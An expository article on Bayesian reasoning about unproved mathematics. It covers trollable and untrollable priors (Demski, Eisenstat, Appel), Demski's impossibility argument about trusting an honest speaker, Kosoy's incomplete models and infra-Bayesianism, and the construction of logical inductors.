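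*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* considers a more drastic response, to stop having credences about such an expressive language. The trouble comes from a model whose consequences a reasoner can never finish working out, so a rational agent might do better with models it can compute. Demski did not accept this conclusion. He pointed out that ordinary prediction may have a similar problem, because a program that updates a small pool of models while searching for better ones departs from conditioning whenever it adds a new model. He still expected logic to be a good target for rational beliefs, partly because it gives a reasoner so much structure for reasoning about itself.

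### Misleading oneself

A reasoner can defeat the troll by proving the theorems first. If it already knows yₙ, it learns nothing from "x implies yₙ". This defence works only if the reasoner proves theorems in an order the troll does not influence. If it instead predicts what the troll will show next and proves that sentence first, it makes the same updates in the same order as if it had waited. Demski remarks that the troll is then manipulating it just as much as before.

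The defence also assumes that the reasoner proves theorems in a good order. This was Demski's main worry, and he describes the troll as only a personification of a bad proof order inside the reasoner's theorem prover.

An ordinary search for proofs can produce a bad order even without a troll. A natural way to test a conjecture x is to assume it and derive consequences until a contradiction appears. A prover that does this systematically will derive every theorem of PA along the way, because the theorems follow from x together with the axioms. If the reasoner conditions on each result in the form "x implies y", it gives itself the same kind of sequence the troll would. Its credence in x will tend to 0 even if x is true and no contradiction ever appears. If it then tries to prove x by contradiction, it will derive consequences of "not x", and its credence in x will climb back towards 1. It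 can avoid this particular trap by checking whether each derivation used the assumption, and conditioning on y itself if the derivation did not.

A reader suggested to Demski the rule of following each "x implies y" with "not x implies y". This rule has a similar effect. Together the two sentences are equivalent to y, since y then holds whether or not x does. Learning y can still change the odds of x, so the effects of the two sentences on those odds may not cancel out.

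Under this rule, the odds of x after n pairs are

P(x and y₁ and ... and yₙ) / P(not x and y₁ and ... and yₙ).

The numerator and denominator of the odds both tend to 0, so the fixed script no longer moves the odds in a known direction. They can settle, drift towards 0 or oscillate forever, depending on the prior and the order of the theorems. A troll who chooses the theorems can still lower the odds as far as he likes.

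The reader also asked what conditions on a theorem prover would keep the credence in an unprovable sentence within a range narrower than 0 to 1. In May 2016 Demski had no answer and did not know whether any proof order would make the credences converge. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reported in January 2018 that Sam Eisenstat had found a prior whose credences converge in every order, provided the reasoner also takes into account how the theorems reach it.

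## A prior that models how theorems arrive

When the reasoners in the previous sections heard a sentence s, they conditioned only on its truth. Eisenstat's idea was to have the reasoner also condition on the fact that the speaker said s at that moment and not something else.

### Why an announcement differs from the fact announced

The Monty Hall puzzle shows how much it can matter whether a reasoner conditions on a fact or on how the fact was revealed. One of three doors hides a car, and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Conditioning on the fact that the car is not behind door 3 leaves doors 1 and 2 with credence 1/2 each. But the host never opens the contestant's door or the door with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either door 2 or door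 3, and we suppose he chooses by tossing a coin. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as he is if it is behind door 1, so conditioning on what he did gives door 2 a credence of 2/3.

As Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities*, conditioning on the bare fact gives the right answer exactly when the speaker is equally likely to report it in every situation where it is true. In the puzzle, the two chances are 1 and 1/2, so the condition fails. Sometimes no speaker could meet it. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the example of someone who reports the roll of a die as either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". He has to say "1 to 4" after a roll of 1 and "3 to 6" after a roll of 5, so the condition requires him to give both reports every time he rolls a 3, when he can give only one.

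A troll resembles the "clever arguer" in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, who is hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law allows him to say only true things about the box, but he can leave out whatever he likes. When Demski presented his results on trolls in 2016, somebody at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that the reasoner was wrong to ignore the source of its information. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* illustrates this with a pit of coloured balls, where what you should conclude from the balls you are shown depends on whether someone picks them at random or by colour. A reasoner that expected the troll to present evidence against x could discount that evidence, but Demski did not yet know how to model this.

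Grünwald and Halpern warn that it is often unclear how likely a speaker is to say each thing. Eisenstat avoids this problem by assuming a very simple speaker, whose announcements are random.

### The construction

The prior starts with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Shorter sentences might have more weight, for example. A random process then produces an infinite sequence of sentences:

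1. Draw a sentence from μ.
2. If a truth table shows that the sentence contradicts the sentences already in the sequence, discard it. Otherwise, add it to the end of the sequence.
3. Repeat forever.

The credence in x is the probability that x appears anywhere in the sequence. The process is certain to add exactly one of x and "not x" eventually, so their credences add up to 1. So far, this is Demski's random theory-building process with truth tables in place of full consistency checks. Eisenstat then treated the sequence as the order in which the reasoner hears announcements, an idea Demski published in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. When the reasoner hears its first theorem, s, it conditions on "the first announcement is s". When it hears a second theorem, t, it conditions on "the second announcement is t", and so on.

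After these updates, the reasoner's credences are those of a process that starts with the announced sentences already in place and draws the rest at random. Learning a theorem therefore has the same effect as adding it to the axioms, so the Bayesian update and the "second update" that worried Demski are now the same. Under the earlier priors, the two methods gave different results. In the example with "A implies B", conditioning gave A a credence of 1/3, while adding the implication as an axiom gave 3/8. Eisenstat's update also gives 3/8 if the process has a tiny weight on announcing the implication.

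### Where the manipulation proof fails

Garrabrant's proof relies on the fact that learning "x implies t" removes none of the credence in "not x". But "x implies t" is unlikely to be the next announcement whether x is true or false, so conditioning on that announcement removes credence from "not x" too. Conditioning multiplies the odds of x by the chance of the announcement if x is true divided by its chance if x is false, and this ratio can be greater than 1/2.

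Suppose, for example, that nearly all the weight of μ is on 50 sentences with weight 0.02 each: x, "not x", and 24 other pairs, each a theorem t and its negation. Truth tables show no connection between different pairs. Implications such as "x implies t" share the tiny remaining weight, so the troll can announce them. He announces "x implies t" for n different theorems.

To find the new credence in x, suppose that k of these n pairs come up before the process draws either x or "not x". The process keeps x only if it draws t rather than "not t" from each of the k pairs and then x rather than "not x". The chance of this is (1/2)^(k + 1). Every k from 0 to n is equally likely, so the new credence in x is the average of the n + 1 terms 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., (1/2)^(n + 1).

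| Implications announced | Credence in x after conditioning on the implications | Credence in x after conditioning on the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 24 | less than 0.0000001 | 0.040 |

The first announcement multiplies the odds of x by 0.6, and the eleventh multiplies them by only 0.91. The troll can still lower the credence in x, but each implication has less effect than the one before.

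The troll with a fixed script fails for the same reason. His script works against a reasoner that conditions on the implications because it shrinks only the numerator of the odds. For Eisenstat's reasoner, the chance of hearing exactly that script shrinks towards 0 whether x is true or false, and the odds depend on the ratio of the two chances.

### The limits on each credence

A sentence x is unsettled if truth tables show that the announcements so far are compatible with both x and "not x". While x is unsettled, its credence stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x).

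The proof is short. The process draws the next sentence from those still allowed, in proportion to their weights. Their weights sum to at most 1, so the chance of drawing x next is at least μ(x). Once drawn, x is kept forever, so the credence in x is at least μ(x). Similarly, the credence in "not x" is at least μ(not x), so the credence in x is at most 1 − μ(not x).

If x and "not x" each have weight 0.02, the credence in x stays between 0.02 and 0.98, and its odds stay between 1/49 and 49. If the odds start even, a troll can halve them at most five times in a row, because a sixth halving would take them to 1/64, below the minimum of 1/49. These limits hold even if the troll has unlimited computing power or knows μ exactly. They also hold when the announcements are not actually random, since the proof uses only the reasoner's credences about what comes next.

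In some cases a troll can reach the lower limit. Suppose the other 0.96 of the weight is on refutable sentences. The troll can truthfully announce that x implies the negation of each of them. If the process then draws any of these sentences, it rules out x. The credence in x therefore falls to about 0.02, the chance that the process draws x first.

### Why the credences converge

Demski's post also proves that the credence in x cannot swing between 0.02 and 0.98 forever, which these limits alone would allow. A reader's comment below the post gives a clearer argument for the hardest step, and the version here uses that argument for a sentence x with weight 0.02.

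Some finite collection of sentences includes x and has all but 0.0002 of the total weight. Counting every draw from μ, including the sentences that the process discards, there is less than a 1% chance that a sentence outside the collection comes up before x, because x has 100 times as much weight as all the outside sentences together. When x comes up, the process either keeps it or discards it because the earlier sentences already rule it out. Either outcome settles x. So, with a probability of more than 99%, whether the process keeps or discards x depends only on the announcements so far and on draws from the collection.

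Whether the process keeps one of the collection's sentences depends on which combinations of truth values for the whole collection are still possible. A collection of k sentences has at most 2ᵏ combinations. Announcements can rule out combinations but never bring one back, so the set of possible combinations stops changing after some number N of announcements.

The credences in x at any two times after that differ by less than 0.01. If both calculations use the same random draws, they can give different results for x only when a sentence outside the collection comes up before x, and the chance of that is less than 1%. The same argument works for any smaller margin with a larger collection, so the credence in x converges, even if no announcement ever settles x.

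The argument also shows that the limit does not depend on the order of the announcements, because the combinations that remain possible in the end depend only on which sentences the reasoner ever hears. A troll who must eventually announce every theorem can influence the credences along the way, but he can't change where they end up. In the example above, the credence in x stays at 0.04 if the troll stops after his 24 implications. If he goes on to announce the 24 theorems, the implications are no longer evidence about x, and its credence returns to 0.5.

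A reasoner that eventually hears every theorem of PA has PA-coherent credences in the limit. No algorithm can compute such credences, so no algorithm can work out, for every sentence and margin of error, how many announcements will bring the reasoner's credence within that margin of its limit and keep it there. The reasoner therefore generally cannot tell whether its credences are close to their limits.

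### Computing the credences

An algorithm can compute the reasoner's credences to any accuracy, because truth tables can show whether the process may add a sentence. The probability of a particular first announcement is its weight divided by the total weight of all sentences that are not contradictions. The algorithm can check sentences one by one until the unchecked ones have very little weight, which gives the total to within a known error. The same method works for each later announcement, and multiplying the results gives the probability of any finite series of announcements.

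To find the credence in x, the algorithm continues the random process from the announcements so far until x is settled. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* identifies the key property: we can know in advance a time by which the process will almost certainly have drawn either x or "not x". If x and "not x" each have weight 0.02, every new sentence has at least a 4% chance of being one of them while x is unsettled. After 170 new sentences, the chance that x is still unsettled is below 0.001. The algorithm can then add up the probabilities of the series that lead to x, or simulate the process many times and count how often it leads to x.

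The time needed depends heavily on μ. If x and "not x" each have a weight of one in a million, the same guarantee requires about 3.5 million new sentences.

### Sentences with little weight

The limits on a credence are useful only for sentences with substantial weight. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 99 sentences can have a weight above 0.01. A reader objected that the credences in all but finitely many sentences can therefore still swing across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The reader also found it unnatural to favour a finite set in arithmetic, where a proof by induction can involve infinitely many sentences that differ only in a number.

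This objection is slightly too strong, because one sentence with a large weight can protect infinitely many others. For any sentence y, "x and (y or not y)" is equivalent to x, so it always has the same credence as x, even if its own weight is tiny. The objection does hold for separate truth-table units, such as unrelated conjectures. Each sentence mentions only finitely many units, so for nearly all units, the sentences that would settle the unit on their own must have a tiny total weight.

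The troll can also cause many swings. In a version of the earlier example with a million equally weighted pairs instead of 25, he announces "x implies t" for 99 theorems, and the credence in x falls from 0.5 to 0.01. He then announces those theorems themselves, which brings the credence back to 0.5, and announces "not x implies t" for 99 new theorems, which raises it to 0.99. Each further move between 0.01 and 0.99 uses another 99 theorems, so he can make about 10,000 moves before he runs out. A reasoner that conditions on the implications is easier to manipulate, because each move takes only 14 theorems that each halve or double its odds, and the troll never runs out.

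Another reader asked whether such a reasoner's credence in an unproved sentence means anything if a troll can move it anywhere within the limits. The reply was that the credences still come from a probability distribution over possibilities that truth tables allow, and that they converge even for sentences nobody can prove. This answers the original worry, that the credences would swing forever, but it is little help to someone who has to make a decision based on the credence during the first 10,000 swings.

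### The cost of checking consistency

A reader also suspected that the process assumes logical omniscience, since it must determine whether each new sentence is consistent with everything so far. Another person replied that it needs only truth tables. These miss some contradictions, so the prior gives some credence to impossible situations. The second person guessed that this was acceptable because the aim was to make the prior untrollable, not to make it good.

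Truth tables can still be far too slow. Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer that receives facts about which of 100 people have a disease, such as "at least 7 people have it". Instead of listing all the possibilities, the computer could store the facts and check each new claim against them, but the check may be hard, and the list may become too long to store. Eisenstat's process has to make such checks at every draw.

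Full checking also rules out uncertainty about hard logical puzzles, as propositional coherence always does. One such puzzle, 3SAT, asks whether any choice of truth values satisfies a long list of conditions of the form "A or not B or C". If none does, the reasoner must give the conjunction of the conditions credence 0 from the start.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* suggests a rule that takes less computation. It rejects a sequence only if the sequence contains some sentences, an explicit statement that they together imply "not s", and also s. A reasoner with this rule could be unsure about a hard 3SAT problem. But according to an update to the post, the rule can reach a point where it forbids both s and "not s". If the process then drops the rule to continue, the reasoner will expect the rule to stop applying to mathematics at some point.

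### A speaker who never changes

Eisenstat's reasoner assumes that every announcement is drawn at random from the same μ, excluding sentences already ruled out. No run of announcements can change this assumption, so the reasoner does not recognise a troll. If it watched someone take a thousand blue balls in a row from the pit, it would still expect the next colours in the same proportions as before. Demski had hoped for a different defence in 2016, in which the reasoner would learn to expect one-sided evidence and discount it.

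A reader asked whether the method works if the announcements are not really random. The reply was that the reasoner only pretends they are, and that the protection holds whatever order they come in. Someone else conceded that escaping the troll this way is a bit of a cheat. The proofs support the first reply about limits and convergence, but they don't show that the credences are accurate. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a contestant might wrongly assume that the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. He would condition on the announcement correctly, given his assumption, and still arrive at a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3 that switching wins.

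The assumption is badly wrong about mathematics, even when nobody is trying to mislead the reasoner. Eisenstat's reasoner, like every computable reasoner with propositionally coherent credences, gives credence 0 to all the theorems of PA being true together. It is therefore certain that some later announcement will conflict with PA, and it remains certain even after a million announcements that are all theorems.

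## Whether a stable reasoner can also learn general laws

Eisenstat's prior protects a reasoner from endless manipulation, but a reasoner that uses it hardly learns from examples. Suppose it hears proofs that the numbers 0 to 999 all pass some test. Let A be the sentence "every number passes". Truth tables do not connect A with its instances, so suppose the reasoner has also heard the theorems "if A, then 0 passes", "if A, then 1 passes" and so on up to 1,000. If A, the instances and their negations all have equal weight in μ, and other sentences have almost none, the reasoner's credence is 5/8 that 1,000 passes and 3/8 that A is true. It would have the same credences if it had heard only "if A, then 1,000 passes". Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting repeated trials, gives another success a probability of 1001/1002 after 1,000 successes in a row.

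The reasoner learns so little because it treats each announcement as a new random draw, limited only by truth-table consistency. Gaifman's condition goes to the other extreme and makes the credence in a general statement depend entirely on its instances. Mercier and colleagues trace its appeal to an old view that "all swans are white" just means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. But in arithmetic the condition leads to credences that no formula can define, so researchers have looked for a computable reasoner that learns some general laws.

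### Learning which constraints hold

Alexander Appel proposed an extension of Eisenstat's prior in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (February 2018). An earlier modification of Demski's prior had drawn random programs that output lists of sentences, so that the reasoner could come to trust a whole list. Appel could not copy this approach because nobody can tell in advance whether a program will ever list a given sentence, so no algorithm could estimate the credences in a known time. The extension instead uses programs that accept or reject a string of sentences within a time limit.

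Truth-table consistency is one possible check, and Eisenstat's prior is the special case that uses only this check. Another check could encode trust in some program T by rejecting any string that contains both "T outputs s on input n" and "not s". A reasoner using this check would believe T's outputs as it learned of them, without having to give positive credence to the whole infinite list in advance.

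The process builds up a string of sentences, starting with an empty string and an empty pool of programs, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random program and run it on every initial part of the string so far. If it rejects any of them or runs out of time, ban it. Otherwise, add it to the pool.
2. Draw a random sentence s, with s and "not s" equally likely. Run every program in the pool on the string followed by s and on the string followed by "not s". Ban any program that rejects both or runs out of time.
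3. Compare the total weight of the programs that accept only s with the total weight of those that accept only "not s". Choose between s and "not s" at random in proportion to these weights, add the chosen sentence to the string, and ban the programs that rejected it.

If the programs that accept only s have a total weight of 0.03 and those that accept only "not s" have a total weight of 0.01, the process adds s with probability 3/4. Appel's formula is undefined when every program accepts both s and "not s", and a coin toss would be the natural choice in that case.

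A reasoner with this prior could learn from the thousand successes. Some program rejects any string in which a number fails the test, and the announcements never rule it out, though they do rule out a program that predicted 500 would fail. A program that favours "1,000 fails" must have accepted all the earlier successes and first go wrong at 1,000. All the weights add up to 1, so the total weight of the programs that first go wrong at the nth number tends to 0 as n grows, while the weight of the correct program stays the same. The reasoner should therefore become more and more confident that the next number will pass.

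Appel gave this argument only informally, and put the prior's expected properties under the heading "handwaving":

- An algorithm can approximate each credence to any accuracy within a time known beforehand.
- The reasoner can condition on constraints as well as on sentences.
- A reasoner that keeps hearing theorems eventually learns every constraint that holds and that a program can check within the time limit.
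- Its credences become coherent in the limit even without full truth-table checks.

The list does not include protection from trolls. When the process draws an unsettled sentence x, the programs in the pool may choose "not x" instead, so x no longer has the guaranteed minimum credence of μ(x) that it had under Eisenstat's prior.

Appel soon found a flaw in the argument for the last property, which relied on the check that needs less computation and looks only for explicitly stated implications. Suppose the string already contains a, b, "a implies not s" and "b implies not not s". These four sentences contradict each other, but the check does not detect this until the process draws s or "not s". The check then rejects both, and the process bans the one it drew.

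A possible repair lets the process stop when a constraint forbids both s and "not s", and rescales the credences to account for runs that stop early. If 30% of runs reach s first, 10% reach "not s" first and 60% stop before reaching either, s gets a credence of 0.75. Appel reported that an algorithm can still approximate these credences in a known time, though with very loose bounds. But the rescaling can violate the probability laws. Suppose half of the runs produce "not s" and then stop, while the other half produce s and then "s and r". The credence in s would be 1/2, but the credence in "s and r" would be 1.

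Appel also found it hard to combine learning what is true with predicting what a speaker will say next. A program that allows only one particular next sentence rejects both s and "not s" whenever the process draws a different sentence, so the process bans the program. The method also requires s or "not s" to appear within a known time, but a good model of a speaker may imply that neither will appear for a very long time.

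### Four assumptions that conflict

Demski argued in March 2020 that this difficulty is unavoidable for a computable Bayesian. He imagined a listener who hears a series of sentences from a speaker, and who distinguishes the sentence X from the event that the speaker says X at time t. According to his argument, the listener cannot meet all of the following conditions:

1. **Rich hypotheses.** For any set of sentences that a program can list, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing that set.
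2. **Belief in honesty.** Given that the speaker says X at time t, the listener's credence in X is 1.
3. **Minimal consistency.** The listener's credences in X and "not X" never add up to more than 1.
4. **Computability.** An algorithm can compute the listener's credences.

The first condition should cover only consistent sets. If the speaker might say both X and "not X", belief in honesty would require credence 1 in each, which minimal consistency forbids. The proof needs only one consistent set, the theorems of PA.

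A computable listener can easily have rich hypotheses about what the speaker will say. Any program that lists sentences can become a slow speaker, which runs the program one step at a time and repeats "1 = 1" whenever a step produces no new sentence. The listener can simulate all these slow speakers and divide its credence among them.

However, it cannot consider every computable speaker. For any computable prediction method, there is a program that always outputs whichever of two symbols the method gives the lower probability, so the method never learns the pattern. Putnam made this argument, and *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a generalisation of it to show that Solomonoff's approach fails to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor. Demski's first condition avoids the problem because it requires only one speaker for each set of sentences,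 and that speaker may be as slow as necessary.

The proof is easiest to follow if the listener gives positive credence, say 0.01, to the hypothesis H that the speaker is reading out a particular list of PA's theorems.

1. The speaker starts reading out the list. H predicts every sentence with certainty, while the alternatives to H all depart from the list sooner or later. If the alternatives taken together give each next sentence an even chance, the listener's credence in H is 0.56 after seven sentences and 0.72 after eight.
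2. Every theorem t appears somewhere on the list. Once the credence in H is above 2/3, the listener's credence that the speaker will say t at that point is also above 2/3.
3. The listener believes that the speaker is honest, so its credence in t itself is above 2/3 too.
4. If c is refutable, "not c" is a theorem and has a credence above 2/3. By minimal consistency, the credence in c is below 1/3.
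5. An algorithm that computed these credences would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

Demski labelled the result a theorem or conjecture. His original conditions allow the listener to spread its credence over infinitely many orders in which the speaker could present PA's theorems, without giving any one order a positive probability. This makes it less obvious that some finite series of sentences would make the listener confident enough. Giving positive probability to one particular list of theorems solves this problem. The listener does not have to know that the list contains exactly the theorems of PA, because the algorithm in the last step only has to compare credences with a threshold.

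A listener can satisfy any three of the conditions by giving up the fourth.

| Condition given up | A listener that meets the other three |
|---|---|
| Rich hypotheses | Eisenstat's reasoner, which gives credence 0 to the speaker announcing all of PA's theorems |
| Belief in honesty | A listener that predicts the speaker's words well but sets its credences in sentences by imaginary coin tosses |
| Minimal consistency | A listener that predicts the speaker's words well and gives every sentence credence 1 |
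| Computability | A listener with a halting oracle, which considers only consistent speakers and complete theories that agree with everything they will ever say |

If a listener's credences are not computable, an algorithm might still be able to produce guesses that converge to them. Mercier and colleagues point out that learning from evidence does not make this harder, since a conditional credence is the ratio of two prior credences. If the algorithm's guesses converge to both priors, and the divisor is above 0, the ratios of the guesses converge to the conditional credence.

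### Whether filtered evidence is the problem

The usual Bayesian advice about selective speakers is to condition on the fact that the speaker said X, not just on X. Demski presented his argument as a difficulty for this advice. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, doubted that selective evidence had much to do with it. The speaker in the proof will eventually announce every theorem, so it leaves nothing out. Shah thought the difficulty was that the listener must reason now about everything an endless process will ever output, which requires a perfect model of the speaker that nobody can have.

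He also asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about what PA proves. It might be confident that the speaker is listing PA's theorems and still expect the speaker to deny some theorem t that has not come up yet. Demski replied that H is a definite program whose output includes t, not a vague belief about "the theorems of PA". A Bayesian who gives H a credence of 0.7 must give at least 0.7 to everything H implies, including what the speaker will say in a million years, even if the Bayesian has not worked out those consequences yet.

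Demski did not accept that a perfect model of the speaker was the problem either. The coin-tossing listener in the table can have such a model, because its predictions about the speaker's words don't affect its beliefs about mathematics. The contradiction appears only when the listener also believes the words. But Demski agreed that his result was better described as a limit on how far Eisenstat's prior could be modified to learn more, and Shah accepted this description.

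*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* responds to Demski's remark that he had no practical example of the problem. It describes two political camps, each with sources of unknown reliability. Anyone persuaded by one camp will believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other camp's, although both camps include reliable sources that report selected facts about the same events. This is a more realistic case of selective evidence than a speaker who recites theorems, but it is a different problem, because Demski's proof assumes honesty and these readers do not know which sources to trust.

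### Honesty without a deadline

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning, thought the assumption of honesty caused the trouble. "The speaker is honest" means that if the speaker *ever* says X, then X is true. The listener may have to wait arbitrarily long to find out whether the speaker will say X, so it is not surprising that such a belief leads to something uncomputable.

Kosoy restated the problem with a learner called Alice, who repeatedly interacts with Bob and Carol. Bob asks Alice yes-or-no questions and rewards her with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Carol tells Alice questions and their answers. Alice could not learn the rule "any answer that Carol will ever give is correct", because applying it might require too much computation. But she might be able to learn the narrower rule that if Bob asks a question at time t and Carol gives the answer by time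 t + 1000, then Carol's answer is correct. If Alice has learned this rule and can simulate Carol, she will correctly answer a question that Carol answers at time 5,000 whenever Bob asks it from time 4,000 onwards.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to everything Alice observes, including Bob's questions, so it cannot express even this weaker rule if Bob's behaviour is too complicated to simulate. Kosoy therefore used an incomplete hypothesis, which predicts only some features of what happens.

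Demski found this unsatisfying because Alice cannot conceive of a perfectly honest speaker, even though an outside observer can see that the rule with a deadline is a practical approximation to honesty. He would have preferred a reasoner that could suspect that a speaker is perfectly honest and then use approximations to reason about that possibility.

Kosoy replied that perfect honesty can be a manageable hypothesis. In her revised version, Bob and Carol both ask questions, let Alice answer, and then reveal the correct answer. Alice can learn the hypothesis that a question has the same correct answer whoever asks it, and she can apply it by remembering the answers she has heard. She can also learn to simulate Carol as Carol speaks, and so answer all of Carol's questions. Each hypothesis is easy enough to use by itself, but to use both together, Alice would have to answer any question from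 Bob that Carol will later answer, however far in the future.

Alice can therefore learn each hypothesis without learning their conjunction. A Bayesian cannot, because if it gives each of two hypotheses a credence of 0.9, it must give at least 0.8 to both being true. Kosoy's position depends on defining belief by behaviour, so that Alice believes a hypothesis if she acts in the best way given that hypothesis. Shah was not convinced that this removed the difficulty. It still seemed to him that a learner that believed it knew everything Carol would ever say would know all of those answers.

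### Learning one feature of a complicated world

Kosoy had already proved a general result about incomplete hypotheses in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. In her simplest example, the observations are bits numbered from 0, and each odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it. The model contains every distribution that satisfies this rule, whatever probabilities the distribution gives to the even-numbered bits.

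The theorem shows that for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster that learns all the true ones. If the distribution that generates the observations belongs to one of the models, the forecasts almost certainly converge to that model. If several models are true at once, the forecasts converge to each of them. Even if an adversary sees the forecasts and chooses the even-numbered bits in response, the forecaster will still learn that the odd-numbered bits are copies.

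A Bayesian could try to get the same result by considering many complete hypotheses. *A simple explanation of incomplete models* describes friends who can each predict some of a series of coin flips, such as the prime-numbered flips or those whose number ends in five. A Bayesian might consider every way of combining the friends' advice, but with 100 friends and 20 kinds of flip, there are 10⁴⁰ ways to choose one friend for each kind.

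The forecaster's guarantee is weaker than the usual one for Bayesians. In the example with the copied bits, its credence that the tenth pair from now will match tends to 1, as does its credence for the thousandth. But the theorem does not guarantee that it ever becomes confident that all future pairs will match. A Bayesian who gives the true distribution a positive prior credence does become confident of this, because its forecasts converge for the whole infinite future. Demski's contradiction requires this confidence, since the listener must believe today that the speaker will follow the list forever. A forecaster that trusts a law only over a limited period ahead is not forced to have an opinion about theorems the speaker will reach much later.

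Kosoy constructs the forecaster as a market in which imaginary gamblers bet against its forecasts. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecasts disagree with it. The forecaster chooses its forecasts so that the gamblers as a group cannot make a profit, so no single gambler can make an unlimited one. The forecasts must therefore come to agree with any model that is true. Kosoy adapted this method from logical inductors, but applied it to sequences of observations instead of sentences of formal logic. She proved that suitable forecasts exist but did not analyse how long they would take to compute.

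The computation may be hard even with few gamblers. According to *on the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, a Bayesian can update quickly on a modest number of hypotheses that are easy to compute. A market, however, has to find a fixed point, which is a set of prices that remain correct after the gamblers react to them. Finding one is often as hard as finding an equilibrium in a game, for which no fast general method is known. The note suggests the problem is manageable for a fairly large class of gamblers, which probably includes those for incomplete models.

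Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Kosoy later developed incomplete models into a theory of decisions called infra-Bayesianism, presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent judges each plan by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution its model allows, so it does not need to estimate how likely each distribution is. If a plan has an expected reward of 10 under one distribution and 2 under another, the agent values it at 2 and prefers a plan with an expected reward of 3 under both.

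Later work has studied how quickly such agents learn. The usual measure is regret, the reward an agent loses because it has to learn the best plan. *linear infra bayesian bandits* discusses the first non-trivial limits on regret for these agents, in a simple class of problems where rewards depend linearly on the agent's choices. Learning to solve these problems did not require an unreasonable amount of data, but nobody had found an efficient algorithm for them. In a finite setting, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent that plans for the worst case over a set of models. Neither result covers agents that reason about theorems or interpret a speaker's words.

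In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) treat a much wider range of problems. Each of their models gives a convex set of distributions over outcomes for every decision, and an adversary may choose from that set based on everything that has happened so far. They prove upper and lower limits on regret, using an agent that forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does to prove the upper limit. The limits do not match exactly, but they are close enough to determine when regret grows no faster than the number of decisions raised to some fixed power below one. Appel and Kosoy do not address computation time, and they think a fuller account of logical uncertainty would also need agents that can reason about their own thinking.

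## Logical induction: beliefs that resist bounded traders

Kosoy adapted her market of gamblers from logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for sentences of formal logic. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose credences are the daily prices in an imaginary market. If its credence in x is 0.40 today, anyone can buy or sell $1 tickets on x for 40 cents each. Its prices only have to meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit them. The reasoner may revise its prices in any way that meets this criterion when it learns a theorem.

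Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from reasoning about unproved mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten others follow.

### What it means to exploit a market

The theorems come from a deductive process, a program that releases a finite batch of sentences each day and never withdraws any. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that obeys truth tables and makes all the released sentences true. New theorems rule out more worlds. The process is complete for PA if it eventually rules out exactly the worlds that conflict with PA.

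A trader is a program that outputs an order each day, such as "buy three tickets on x and sell two on y". It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The order can depend on all prices through today's, but it must vary continuously with them. For example, a trader cannot buy one ticket whenever the price is below 0.50 and sell one otherwise, because it would then trade at every price. It can buy one ticket at 0.45, half a ticket at 0.475 and nothing at 0.50, then sell gradually more as the price rises.

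A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value its tickets would have if that world were true. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 0.50, and a trader buys one ticket every day. If the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, when its tickets are still worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10, each new ticket adds 50 cents in every plausible world, so the trader exploits the market. The same strategy fails on an undecidable sentence. After 100 days, the trader is $50 ahead in some plausible worlds and $50 behind in others, and both amounts keep growing. The market can therefore keep an undecidable sentence at 0.50 forever.

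A trader can also make money from sentences that nobody settles. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader spends $5 on ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each. PA proves neither sentence, but it proves "φ or ψ". Once the process releases that theorem, at least ten of the tickets pay out in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

This criterion is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books, which rules out any uncertainty about theorems. A logical inductor can lose money on theorems it has not yet learned to recognise, as long as no efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it.

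### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that turns any deductive process into a logical inductor. It combines the efficient traders into one large trader and then finds prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing. The construction works roughly as follows:

1. List all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. Trader number k joins the market on day k.
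2. For each whole number b, make a copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars. Shrink each of the copy's orders enough that its losses cannot exceed b dollars in any plausible world.
3. Multiply the orders of that copy by 1/2^(k + b), and add up the orders of all the copies. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader can never lose more than that.
4. On day n, choose prices at which the combined order gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

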